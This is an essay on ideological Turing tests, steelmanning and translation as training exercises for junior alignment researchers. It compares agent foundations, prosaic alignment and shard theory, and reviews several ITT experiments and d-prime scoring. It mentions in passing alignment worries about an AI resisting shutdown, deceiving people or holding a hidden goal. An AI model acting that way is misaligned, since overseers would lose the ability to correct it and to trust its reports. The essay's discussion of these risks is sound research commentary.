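# Ideological Turing tests and steelmanning between rival alignment frameworks as research training

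## What is an ideological Turing test, and why would an alignment mentor set one?

An ideological Turing test (ITT) checks whether a person can state a view they reject so well that its supporters accept the statement or mistake it for one of their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a human judge converses with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The idea began in politics, and Pablo's entry *Ideological Turing test*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives "political Turing test" as another name. Some mentors in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, think a newcomer should be able to pass an ITT.

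In this exercise, a trainee, meaning a junior researcher working under a mentor, writes the case for a rival school of alignment research as its members would make it. The trainee then shows the text to a holder, someone who believes the view, and the holder says what the text gets wrong. This holder check is weaker than a blind test, because the holder knows that an outsider wrote the text and may be polite. In a blind test, judges read the trainee's text mixed in with texts by real holders and guess who is pretending. The Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers post their work, has a topic page for *Ideological Turing Tests*, so the idea circulates in the field, but the page doesn't show how often mentors set the exercise.

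### Krugman's claim and Caplan's bet

In *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, an interview for the site Five Books, its editor Sophie Roell asked the economist Paul Krugman whether liberals felt so sure of being right that they need not pay much attention to conservative arguments. Krugman replied that it was conservatives who didn't pay attention to liberal arguments. He said a liberal "can talk coherently about what the conservative view is" because liberals listen. But if you ask a fierce opponent of Keynesian economics (the school that favours government spending to end a slump) to explain a Keynesian argument, he said, "they can't do it".

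Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011). He found the claim self-congratulatory but testable. He thought the ability to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents" was a genuine symptom of objectivity, and he proposed a way to measure it. Caplan would join a chat room with five random liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman would then take the same test with five libertarians with doctorates, and libertarian readers would question them and vote. Caplan bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and he offered to go first.

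Caplan's confidence rests more on training than on politics. He argued that nobody gets a doctorate in economics from Princeton without learning the arguments about market failure and Keynesian macroeconomics, but a student can leave without knowing how a libertarian differs from a conservative. The curriculum therefore teaches libertarians the majority's view without teaching the majority theirs. This is a guess based on Caplan's own student years in the 1990s, and it is flattering to his side. But the same thing could happen in any small field where trainees learn one school of thought from their supervisor and the others from hearsay.

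In Caplan's design, the voters hold the view being imitated. Eugine_Nier, a commenter under the post, suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool fellow liberals much more easily than conservatives. If so, a mentor is the wrong person to grade a trainee's account of a rival school, since both may have the same mistaken picture of it. Caplan also wanted to compare economists with other economists, and intellectuals with other intellectuals rather than with television hosts.

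He also treated the test's results as evidence about which views are right. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if almost everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, as he believed happens with free trade. A mentor doesn't need to accept this argument, because the exercise might help a trainee whichever school turns out to be correct.

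Caplan's post also falls slightly short of its own standard, because its quotation of Krugman leaves out his opening words, "In my experience". The omission turns Krugman's impression into a flat claim about two political camps. A reader named Ben pointed this out in the comments the next day, and Krugman would presumably have caught it sooner if someone had shown him the passage before it was posted.

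### Mill, Rapoport and Dennett

Caplan drew on John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who knows only their own side of a case "knows little of that". The same passage applies more directly to trainees, because Mill argued that a student should hear opposing arguments from people "who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just "from his own teachers" with the refutations attached. Mill thought that most of the argument for an opinion on a contested subject (three-quarters of it, in morals and politics) consists in answering whatever seems to favour its rivals. So a student who has met only weakened versions of the rival views does not know why their own opinion is true, even if it is.

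The economist David Friedman told a story in a comment on Caplan's post that could illustrate the passage. By his account, which is the only one we have, a friendly stranger at Harvard in 1964 asked him how he could possibly support Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and could not answer, and the same thing happened on the next two issues. At the end, the stranger delicately asked whether Friedman was defending these positions as a joke.

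Mill made an exception for mathematics. Students of geometry need not hear anyone deny the theorems, because all the argument is on one side. He did not extend the exception to natural science, where another theory might always explain the same facts. When a doctrine has no living opponents, he wanted people to invent them and give them the best arguments available. This is close to steelmanning, which means building the strongest version of an argument, whether or not its supporters have made it. Alignment researchers argue over the practice.

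In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, excerpted in The Marginalian (2014), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says a critic should restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Dennett credited this rule to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. Rapoport took the core of it from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers and wanted it for conflicts in which each side feels too threatened to listen. Caplan turned this way of calming conflicts into a test that a person can fail.

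In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser observed that people in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule, and allowed that in many cases it may not be worth the effort. He valued it as a reader, because a critic who follows it saves outsiders a great deal of time in assessing a dispute. A trainee choosing between research programmes could save time in the same way.

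### Three schools a trainee might have to restate

Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical and conceptual theory of agency, goals and optimisation before relying on particular AI systems. Its basic question is what an agent is. Alex Altair begins *My research agenda in agent foundations* with optimisation, which he describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. He wants a formal definition that sensibly classifies awkward cases, such as a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle and a species evolving, and measures how much optimisation each involves. Progress means finding such a definition, then proving theorems from it that apply to real systems. Altair puts theory first because he thinks people may get only one chance to build a powerful AI that is safe.

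This school is small but active. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, and an index of posts on *Agent foundations* lists a new mathematical paper by Vanessa Kosoy from April 2026. A 2025 post, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, praises the mission of Dovetail, a research group in the field, and criticizes much machine-learning research for "merely following empirical gradients towards capable systems".

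Prosaic alignment tries to align AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, and its researchers judge progress by measured results. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the yearly survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes similar work. Researchers use lightweight tools to read a model's internal states and detect, for example, a hidden goal. They get feedback from experiments on stand-in tasks, without waiting for a complete account of how the model works.

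Prosaic alignment research assumes that AI will improve smoothly enough for what researchers learn from today's models to carry over to tomorrow's. This assumption appears in the survey's entry on steering, which means adjusting a model's internal states without retraining it. *Inference-time* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the technique, including that "things are generally smooth", that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first try. The list covers only one technique, and a prosaic researcher could reject half of it, but the first assumption is probably the one that most divides the prosaic school from agent foundations.

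The same survey's page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) collects the worries of an older and gloomier view, for example that small errors in specifying human values could be catastrophic, and that an AI pursuing a goal has reason to resist shutdown. The page is based on a list that the researcher David Dalrymple published in August 2023. According to a machine-written summary of a July 2026 podcast, StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe under 5%, down from 70% in 2022, and thinks prosaic techniques are working better than expected. I would not rely much on a machine's summary of one researcher's opinion, but it suggests that a trainee who prepares for this sort of test from a three-year-old post may be restating a view its author no longer holds.

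Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain what values a learning process actually produces. Its central claim is that training forms many context-dependent influences on decisions, called shards, which together make up a system's values. One shard might pull a person toward cake when they see a bakery, and another might make them drop everything when a friend is in trouble, with no single goal behind both. Shard theorists use humans as evidence about AI because they think both learn by gradually adjusting networks that start out more or less random, in response to prediction and reward. For them, progress means explaining this process well enough to predict which values a given kind of training will produce.

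The schools are loosely defined. In an online argument in 2025, one agent foundations researcher listed Turner among the people doing agent foundations. A mentor looking for someone who holds a particular view therefore has to ask what that person believes, since the name of their school may not show it.

### The missing feedback

A trainee in prosaic alignment can often find out that an idea is bad by running an experiment, but in agent foundations there may be no experiment to run. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) wrote that he found it hard even to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, and that being asked about them felt like being asked why he hadn't "soldered up a prototype". Powerful agents did not exist yet, existing models did not in his view display the phenomenon he wanted to understand, and he thought he already had enough information and only needed to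 understand it. So he reads mathematics, tries to prove theorems, looks for earlier papers and checks his thinking with other researchers. He put more weight on that last check in his earlier agenda, where he wrote that if he can't eventually convince other people that he has understood a concept, he may still be wrong even if he no longer feels confused.

An anonymous commenter replied that a proof gives certainty about what follows from a definition but not about whether the definition fits the world, so a theorist who never experiments can keep proving true theorems about the wrong object. The commenter added that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and both can be studied. (AI agents have become considerably more capable since that exchange in August 2025, which makes them harder to ignore.) Another commenter, aysja, replied that Galileo's account of relative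 motion and Turing's machines came from philosophical and mathematical thinking. The first commenter objected to grouping philosophy with mathematics. They argued that philosophy is necessary, but that the certainty mathematics seems to offer is unjustified until someone knows that the mathematical model is useful for the problem at hand. They also argued that aysja's examples succeeded only because scientists later used experiments to fix flaws in the early versions and reject some approaches entirely.

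Even in aysja's version of the history, correction can take a long time. When a reader of Altair's earlier agenda asked what his feedback loops were, another reader warned that too much pressure for fast feedback would push people toward whatever is easy to measure. That reader noted that Einstein was already puzzling over light at sixteen and had nothing to publish for about ten years. This may be a fair defence of Einstein, but it is little help to a trainee who has to decide this year which questions are worth working on.

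Mill's exception for geometry also covers the theorems of agent foundations. Once researchers have fixed their definitions, nobody needs a rival to check the theorems. Choosing the definitions is different, because several accounts of agency are open and a trainee tends to adopt the mentor's. The choice is part of a framing, the concepts and assumptions through which a researcher sees a problem, and researchers often inherit a framing without examining it. Prosaic trainees have the same difficulty with the assumption that a method will keep working on models nobody has built. Their experiments test only whether it works on the models they have.

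Suppose a trainee learned alignment from someone who thinks humanity gets only one chance to get it right. When asked to make the case for prosaic alignment, the trainee writes that prosaic researchers patch today's models and hope for the best. Someone who holds the prosaic view reads this and objects that they expect AI to improve smoothly, so most future failures will appear first in weaker systems, where people can still fix them. The trainee learns what the rival school believes, and also that "one chance" is a premise of their own school. That premise rests on a view about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous, and nobody in the trainee's group had ever had to defend it.

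This rationale for the exercise is an argument rather than a finding. Its weak point is that someone who holds the rival view can tell a trainee that the restatement gets the view wrong, but cannot settle which school is right about AI. The two schools may also share an error that neither will point out to the other. The anonymous critic quoted the AI safety advocate Conor Leahy as saying that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning "without regular contact with reality", and another person's abstract reasoning may not provide that contact.

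The case for the test is that a trainee has few other good ways to find the assumptions in a framing. The trainee cannot experiment on an AI that does not exist, and the mentor who supplied the framing will find it hard to see those assumptions. A competent researcher who rejects the framing is one of the few people likely to notice them. But that researcher will object in the vocabulary of another school, and a trainee who cannot state that school's view is likely to mistake the objections for confusion.

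## How does passing the test differ from steelmanning and from translation?

A mentor who asks a trainee to write up a rival school's view could get back an ITT answer, a steelman, a summary of what the school's members have written, or a translation of their view into the concepts of the trainee's own framework. The four can look similar, but different people judge them, and a sentence that ruins one may be fine in another.

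| | Who judges it | What counts as an error | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Anyone who has the original texts | Adding something the texts don't contain, or leaving out a main point | Learning quickly what a school has published |
| ITT answer | A holder | Giving a belief or a reason that a holder would disown | Learning why holders believe it, and predicting what they would say about a new case |
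| Steelman | The writer, or anyone else who wants to know whether the conclusion is true | Leaving a gap in the argument, or missing a stronger one | Finding out whether the conclusion might be right |
| Translation | Someone at home in both frameworks | Changing what the view implies | Using a rival's idea in one's own work |

Most definitions of a steelman call for the strongest version of a view without saying who decides what is strong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *in favor of steelmanning* (2023), argues that the person building the steelman decides, because that person is the one trying to learn something. The post compares a steelman to fan fiction about somebody else's idea. If the idea's owner dislikes the result, the writer may have more to learn from them but hasn't made a mistake. In an ITT, by contrast, an answer is mistaken if someone who holds the view disowns it.

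After *steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* appeared on Reddit, many readers objected that a steelman by definition needs the other person's approval, although none of the definitions cited in the post included that condition. Under the readers' definition, someone who holds the view would have to check a steelman, as in an ITT, and much of the difference between the two would disappear.

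### One claim written four ways

Take a trainee in agent foundations and a central prosaic claim, that researchers can improve present training methods step by step until those methods suffice to align very capable AI. The four passages below are inventions for illustration. The trainee's summary might read:

> Prosaic researchers think today's training methods, if people keep improving them, will be enough to align much more capable AI. They try each improvement on existing models, see what still goes wrong and work on that next.

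A prosaic researcher would probably find nothing false here. But the passage gives no reason to believe the claim, so a trainee could write it without knowing of one. The ITT answer has to supply the reason, in the voice of someone who accepts it:

> Every method we have fails somewhere, and we find out where by using it. I expect AI to improve gradually, so the failures that would matter in a very capable model should appear earlier in weaker ones, where we can survive them and fix them. If models started jumping from harmless to dangerous with no warning signs, I'd stop believing this.

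The last sentence states a crux, a belief that the holder's conclusion depends on. It is probably the hardest sentence to get right, because a trainee can't copy it from a slogan. Someone who actually holds the view might say that sudden jumps would make them more cautious but wouldn't change their mind about the method, and the trainee would then have to revise the answer.

The steelman doesn't have to sound like anyone:

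> Step-by-step improvement may never show that a very capable AI is safe, but it may only need to produce a model reliable enough to do honest alignment research faster than people can. That model could then work out the theory of agency we are missing.

Someone in agent foundations will like this argument because it ends with a theory of agency. Some prosaic researchers do hope to hand alignment research over to AI. But a prosaic researcher who thinks nobody will ever need a theory of agency would rightly say "that isn't why I believe it", even though the argument might still be a good one.

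For the translation, the trainee could borrow Alex Altair's account of optimisation:

> Training steers a system into a small region of the space of possible agents, and each improvement in the method corrects the aim. The prosaic claim is that researchers can keep correcting it as the agents become more capable, because no single miss will be fatal.

The trainee can now ask, in terms that make sense in agent foundations, whether the aim improves faster than the harm from a miss grows. But in translating, the trainee has also called the trained system an agent, a word from their own framework, and a prosaic researcher may doubt that a language model has any settled goal for training to aim at. Someone who holds the prosaic view would notice the word, while the trainee's own colleagues probably wouldn't.

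A commenter under *steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* described an exercise that uses two questions to separate an ITT answer from a steelman. The philosopher Peter Boghossian finds two people who disagree, has each write down their best reason, and has each guess what the other wrote. He then asks each person whether the other's guess is right and, if it isn't, whether it is better than what they wrote. The commenter remembered the guesses usually being wrong and couldn't recall anyone calling one better. This is one person's memory, and people may be slow to admit that a stranger has improved on their best reason. Still, a trainee who guesses someone's reason incorrectly shouldn't assume that they have found a better one.

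### Bensinger and Davis

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argued that people steelman far too often. He thinks a discussion should mostly consist of learning about the subject, trying to pass each other's ITT and looking for cruxes. By passing he means describing a person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, with or without their jargon. His main argument is that what somebody believes is a question of fact, and steelmanning replaces that belief with a different one, which makes it harder to notice the person's mistakes and understand what they do. He accepts steelmanning as a way to brainstorm, as long as the person doing it admits to changing the subject.

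Bensinger quotes two people who agree with him. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, thought steelmanning was for people who have heard only a garbled version of an idea, such as Deepak Chopra's quantum mechanics, and want to imagine what a sensible physicist might have meant. He wrote that with someone you respect, you should try to pass their ITT, and offer a steelman only to show them your own assumptions.

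Yudkowsky also described an honest way to use a steelman. You tell the other person that you reject their reason for X but accept X for a reason of your own, and you ask whether that is enough to move on. They may say it isn't, because their later conclusions depend on the original reason. This could easily happen in the prosaic example. Someone who trusts step-by-step improvement because they expect failures to show up early has a reason to study the failures of today's models, while someone who trusts it because they expect AI to take over alignment research has a reason to study whether models do research honestly. The trainee and the holder of the view could therefore agree on the claim and still disagree about what to work on next.

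Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, takes the opposite view from Bensinger. An ITT measures how well you can model another person's model of the world, but Davis usually wants to model the world itself. He couldn't pass for a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and he accepts this because he already has strong reasons to doubt both and too little time to learn what he would need to pass. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass his ITT before they criticise him, since he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. But he thinks people who want to learn from a flawed criticism normally repair it before answering. He compares this to accepting a proposed change to your code with changes of your own, which programmers do so often that they have no special name for it.

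Davis's strongest argument is the one about critics, and it applies to trainees. An agent-foundations trainee who spots a real flaw in the prosaic claim should point it out without first spending a month learning to sound like a prosaic alignment researcher.

The comparison with extrasensory perception helps a trainee less, because Davis has independent grounds for rejecting extrasensory perception, while a trainee who rejects prosaic alignment may have little more than a mentor's opinion. The programming analogy also depends on being able to run the edited code, and there is no similar way to test an edited argument that present methods will suffice for very capable AI. Davis admits that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes make an argument worse, and calls asking them to try the ITT first "a crucial remedy", but expects to need it rarely. It would be needed more often where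 people can't easily tell whether they have made an argument better or worse.

Replying in the comments under his own post, Bensinger wrote that people use "steelmanning" both for finding a better argument for a claim P and for replacing P with a more plausible claim Q. The two are hard to tell apart in conversation because people rarely spell out their whole argument. He thought steelmanning did the most harm with views that rest on unfamiliar background assumptions. Rival alignment frameworks rest on such assumptions, so his advice is more useful to a trainee than to two colleagues from the same school of thought.

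In a later review of his own post, Davis complained that the community had reversed its position on steelmanning. In 2008 the writer Steven Kaas had advised anyone interested in truth to fix their opponents' arguments for them. In 2017 Yudkowsky announced that he and Karnofsky were on record against steelmanning, and Davis objected that this cited two names instead of giving a reason. The objection is a little unfair, since both men gave reasons, which Bensinger's post quotes. They were also discussing how to treat a person, while Kaas was discussing arguments. A commenter replying to Davis drew this distinction, and thought steelmanning suited positions and the ITT suited people one hopes to persuade or work with. The commenter couldn't say which situation was more common. That hardly matters to a mentor, because a training exercise should address what the trainee is bad at, however often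 it comes up.

### Is translation avoidable?

Another commenter spent a couple of months thinking about Bensinger's position and still couldn't accept it, because all communication seemed to involve translation. On this view, people want to put a speaker's thinking into their own concepts, not just repeat the sounds, so they have to look for the version that makes the most sense. If somebody keeps talking about "cake" and mentions putting it in their purse, a sensible listener starts to wonder what they mean by "cake". The commenter recommended keeping track of the best translation so far and of whatever fits it worst. In the prosaic example, the worst fit is the word "agent".

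The commenter once spent over an hour defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if the future is already fixed, against a religious acquaintance. At the end, the acquaintance said compatibilism had to be true in some sense, because people have free will and God still knows everything they will do. The acquaintance had objected only to the wording, which they found misleading. If either of them had tried translating earlier, they would have seen how much they agreed on.

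A remark in the same comment suggests that passing an ITT may not prove understanding. In an ongoing discussion, the commenter could pass the other person's ITT "pretty well" but couldn't steelman them, and this seemed to be what kept the commenter from understanding them. A trainee could plausibly become fluent in a view in the same way and get nothing from it. They might write that failures will appear first in weaker models, and a prosaic researcher might agree, while the trainee still has no idea what would have to be true of agents for this to happen. The remark describes only one conversation, and the commenter may have overrated their own performance, since nobody mentions having someone who holds the view check it.

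Philosophers of language have a stronger version of the argument for translation. Katharina Stevens (2025), in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, sets out Donald Davidson's problem of interpreting a stranger whose language you don't speak. You can't work out what the stranger means without knowing what they believe, or the reverse. Davidson's answer is to assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world as you see it. On his account, the same problem arises whenever meaning is unclear, so an interpreter always starts from some of their own beliefs.

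Stevens points out that this assumption has limits in an argument, because people can't take for granted what they disagree about. Two alignment researchers who disagree about whether AI will improve gradually can still use their shared knowledge of machine learning to settle what each means by "reward" or "model". So a trainee can translate the vocabulary fairly freely but has to keep the disputed premise unchanged, even if it looks strange in the new setting. John Wentworth does this methodically by looking for a delta, a small difference in belief that, when put into his own model, reproduces most of another person's conclusions.

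### Do you have to pass the test before you can steelman?

A reader of Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman ideas they didn't understand, and whether they had to pass an ITT first. Davis agreed that they would if understanding were all or nothing. Someone who would do very badly on an ITT should say "I don't get it" and not attempt a steelman. But he thinks people often understand a text they could never have written well enough to take something useful from it.

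Another commenter explained why this might not be enough. Suppose a person holds a position for five reasons. When they write it up, they leave out one reason because it seems too obvious, and two more because they are subtle and the post is already long. They express the remaining two imperfectly, and the reader slightly misunderstands them. A reader who now builds a steelman is strengthening two distorted reasons out of five, without knowing how they support the conclusion, and may well end up with something weaker than the original. A reader who could pass the ITT would be able to fill in the missing reasons, but one who never tries to pass it may not learn that any are missing.

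In the prosaic example, the reason too obvious to mention could be that AI will improve gradually. A trainee who reads only that prosaic researchers test their methods on current models might try to help by proposing better tests. Better tests wouldn't address the trainee's real objection that we may not learn anything about later models by testing current ones.

People can also steelman a view without understanding those who hold it. A group with no socialists can work together to find the best argument for socialism, but it can't run an ITT because it has no socialist to judge the result. Similarly, someone who had never read a prosaic researcher could find a good argument that AI will improve gradually.

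The disagreement mostly goes away once people say what they claim for the steelman. Someone who offers "a good argument for P" makes no claim about anyone's beliefs and needs to know only the subject. But offering "a better argument for P than yours" means comparing two arguments, which requires the grasp of the holder's reasoning that an ITT tests. The commenter who could pass an ITT but couldn't steelman shows that passing doesn't guarantee a steelman. It can still help, and *in favor of steelmanning* acknowledges that an ITT can make a later steelman stronger.

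### Matching the exercise to the trainee

Stevens offers a way to combine the skills. In her terms, egocentric charity means reading an argument so that it looks strong to the interpreter, as in steelmanning. Emic charity means reading it so that the interpreter can see why it looks strong to the person who made it, which is close to an ITT answer. Stevens argues that either one does harm alone, because egocentric charity can turn another person's argument into a way to present the interpreter's own reasons, while emic charity can leave the interpreter understanding the arguer's reasons without asking whether they might be good. She recommends complex charity, in which the interpreter might begin with the arguer's point of view and then look for a way to make it meaningful to themselves. Her argument is philosophical and she doesn't test it on students, but it applies to the trainee who can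 recite the prosaic case and do nothing with it.

A trainee who thinks the members of a rival school are confused should begin by writing an ITT answer and having someone who holds the view check it, because steelmanning would let the trainee replace the confusing parts before learning what they mean. A trainee whose answers already satisfy people who hold the view, but who gets no research ideas from it, needs translation. Steelmanning helps later, when deciding whether a claim is true and worth building on, because by then it no longer matters who thought of the best argument. A summary is enough for someone who only needs to know what a school has published.

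Whichever exercise the mentor chooses, the trainee has to do the improving. Scott Aikin and John Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes a student who objects clumsily to John Rawls's theory of justice and a professor who restates the objection as a much better one. The student may learn how to make the point well, but a professor who does this every time is doing the students' thinking for them. A mentor could do the same with a vague ITT answer by reading into it the reasons a prosaic researcher would have given.

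Aikin and Casey also warn that improving a view can make its earlier critics look foolish. If a trainee's steelman replaces the published prosaic argument, an agent-foundations researcher who answered the published one will seem to have attacked a straw man. The trainee can avoid this by labelling the steelman as their own.

Steelmanning is much easier to grade than an ITT answer. A law teacher writing on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy sometimes tests a version of it in exams by asking students to write up both sides of an argument. The teacher can recognise a good legal argument for either side without finding anyone who believes it. An agent-foundations mentor could mark a steelman of the prosaic claim in much the same way, but would need to find a prosaic researcher willing to read an ITT answer.

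## How is the test run, and what counts as a pass?

The number of holders a mentor has to find depends on how strict the test is. A holder check needs only one. A blind written test needs several holders to write answers and several more to judge them, and live questioning needs them all to be available at the same time.

### Blind written tests

In a written test, the organiser asks people on both sides of a dispute the same questions. Some give their own views, others answer as if they held the opposite view, and the judges see all the answers without names.

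Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran the first of several such tests in 2011. As The Volokh Conspiracy described it, fifteen atheists and Christians each answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian, and readers voted on who was pretending. According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners*, 93 Christians judged the Christian answers. Libresco's own entry convinced 78% of them, the highest share. She later converted to Catholicism, so she may have been unusually well placed to answer as a Christian. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%, but one of the real Christians convinced only 30%.

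Judges in these tests look for giveaways, and they can all rely on the same mistaken one. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco (2013) recalled a Catholic who won while posing as an atheist because many atheist judges were sure no Christian would enjoy the webcomic SMBC. Bryan Caplan, who also voted, wrote on Econlib (2011) that he took dwelling on the problem of evil as a strong sign of a fake atheist because he had rarely heard real atheists emphasize it.

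Libresco decided that her first questions to the atheists had been too predictable, so the next year she asked stranger ones. The answers became more varied, and some of the real atheists called each other fakes. Christians also had trouble recognizing each other. In Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), the two best atheist impostors convinced 68% and 60% of Christian judges, while two sincere Christians convinced 35% and 21%. Libresco wondered whether her mostly conservative Christian readers had marked down liberal Christians. A year later, two Catholics finished above all five real atheists in Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013).

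The same thing happened to a participant in a test about social justice run by a blogger called Ozy. The participant reported on *Alas, a Blog* that 75% of readers believed the entry written in the opponents' voice, while the sincere entry tied for the most doubted of the genuine entries from its side. The participant blamed haste for this result.

*Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* (2015) explains how LessWrong user Raelifin set up a test between vegetarians and omnivores. Coin flips decided whether each entry came from a vegetarian or an omnivore and whether it was sincere. Judges gave a probability that each entry was sincere, rather than a yes-or-no vote. Fifty-three people judged thirteen entries and got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing. They gave the impostors an average credibility of 59% and the sincere writers 55%. Vegetarian judges did no better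 than omnivores, even on vegetarian entries.

The probabilities also showed how overconfident the judges were. Only eight of the 53 scored better than someone who answered "50%" every time. The form may have exaggerated this a little because it offered only multiples of ten, so a judge with a very slight hunch had to answer 60%.

### Spoken tests and live questioning

A questioner can keep asking after a writer would have chosen to stop, so Caplan's original proposal had an hour of questions in a chat room. Libresco also wanted to replace essays with chat logs, as she wrote in Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), but she already had trouble getting judges to finish a set of essays.

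Joshua Fox's playtest report describes a spoken version that two LessWrong groups in Israel tried in early 2018. A volunteer picked a topic from a board, such as homeschooling or veganism, and spoke for 90 seconds on each side, with 20 seconds to prepare each speech. The audience voted on whether each speech was convincing and which side the speaker was really on, and then the speaker told them. Fox published no vote counts. He noticed that some speakers tried to make a good argument, which is steelmanning, while others tried to sound like a believer, which is what an ITT tests. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment with both debates and written answers.

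Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise revisited I*, study people who can talk a specialty's language without doing its work. One of their examples shows what questioning can bring out. Harry Collins, a sociologist, had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists when, in 2000, he argued with Barry Barish, the physicist who directed the LIGO detector project. Collins took the side of a dissenting scientist who wanted more research on noise in a 40-metre prototype before anyone built the 4-kilometre machines. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length of the full-size machines would provide the remaining sensitivity they needed.

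That sounds decisive to an outsider, but Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power-recycling", a set-up the large machines would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that a new set-up could add noise, though he considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Collins thought that a reader who couldn't come up with a good reply at that point knew less of the field's language than he did, even if the explanation had seemed clear. A trainee who has memorised the case for prosaic alignment would have the same trouble answering the first good objection.

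Hard questions can also be unfair to the impostor. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a version in which the impostor must survive long questioning by experts without making the view look irrational. A commenter objected that some views have no good answer to some arguments, so an impostor who understood such a view perfectly would still fail because the view is weak. Putting the same questions to people who actually hold the view solves most of this problem, because the judges can see whether they also fail to answer them.

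### Three ways to pass

Under the strictest criterion, an impostor passes if judges can't tell them from someone who really holds the view more often than chance. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) applies this criterion to Turing's original game, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Judges picked the model LLaMa-3.1 as the human 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the people it was up against. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time.

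The ELIZA figure shows that these judges could catch a bad imitation. Raelifin's test didn't include a deliberately weak imitation for comparison. Its judges may have done badly because the impostors understood the other side, or because a short text about diet reveals too little about its writer. A mentor could check for this second problem by including an answer from someone who has barely read the rival school. If the judges believe that answer too, the trainee's pass is very little evidence of understanding.

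A second kind of criterion uses agreement ratings. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked people to give reasons for and against their own position on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Other people then rated how far they agreed with each reason on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written it. On the absolute criterion, a reason written by an opponent of a position passed if someone who held that position chose "agree" or "strongly agree". On the relative criterion, it only had to match the average rating, rounded to the nearest point, that people who held the position gave to reasons from their own side.

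The two criteria can require very different scores. Vegans gave other vegans' reasons an average of 6.00, so under the relative criterion a non-vegan imitating them needed a 6, or "agree". Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, so a vegan could pass with "neither agree nor disagree". The relative criterion is fairer to someone imitating a lukewarm or divided group, but it can make the test very easy to pass.

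Someone who holds a view may agree with a reason that no holder would ever give, so a good steelman could pass a test of agreement without being mistaken for a holder's answer. Brand and colleagues also rewrote third-person answers in the first person and removed insults before anyone rated them. One writer had called opponents "idiots" for fearing that vaccines would make them magnetic, and the raters saw the fear without the insult. This editing was sensible for comparing arguments, but a judge would have learned a lot from the insult about how well the writer understood the other side.

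The third criterion is approval by someone who holds the view being described. According to Econlib, Robyn Dawes and colleagues used a form of it in 1972, when they asked supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War to accept or reject statements that people from both camps had written for them. The holder check is the same test with one holder and one text.

### Measuring detection with d-prime

Percentages of correct guesses can mislead, because a judge who calls everything real will get every real statement right. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* deals with this by using d-prime (d′), a measure from signal detection theory:

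d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of real holders' statements that judges call real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of impostors' statements that they call real. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Judges who believe 84% of the real statements and 16% of the fakes therefore have a d′ of about 2. If they believe real and fake statements at the same rate, d′ is 0, which means they can't tell the two apart.

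Libresco's 2011 Christian round gives a rough example. One entry carries both labels, atheist and Christian, and is best left out. Christian judges believed the eight remaining Christians 58.5% of the time on average and the six atheists 49.3% of the time:

d′ = z(0.585) − z(0.493) ≈ 0.21 − (−0.02) = 0.23

That is only slightly better than guessing. The atheists who judged the same answers did worse, believing the real Christians 52.9% of the time and the atheists posing as Christians 55.2%, for a d′ of about −0.06. The difference is small and comes from only fourteen entries, but it fits the suspicion that people are easily fooled by their own side's imitation of an opponent.

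A mentor can't tell from an average like this how any one person did. The six atheists included in that 49.3% average ranged from 23% to 78%, so some failed badly even though the judges as a group could barely tell who was pretending.

### Six judges and one impostor

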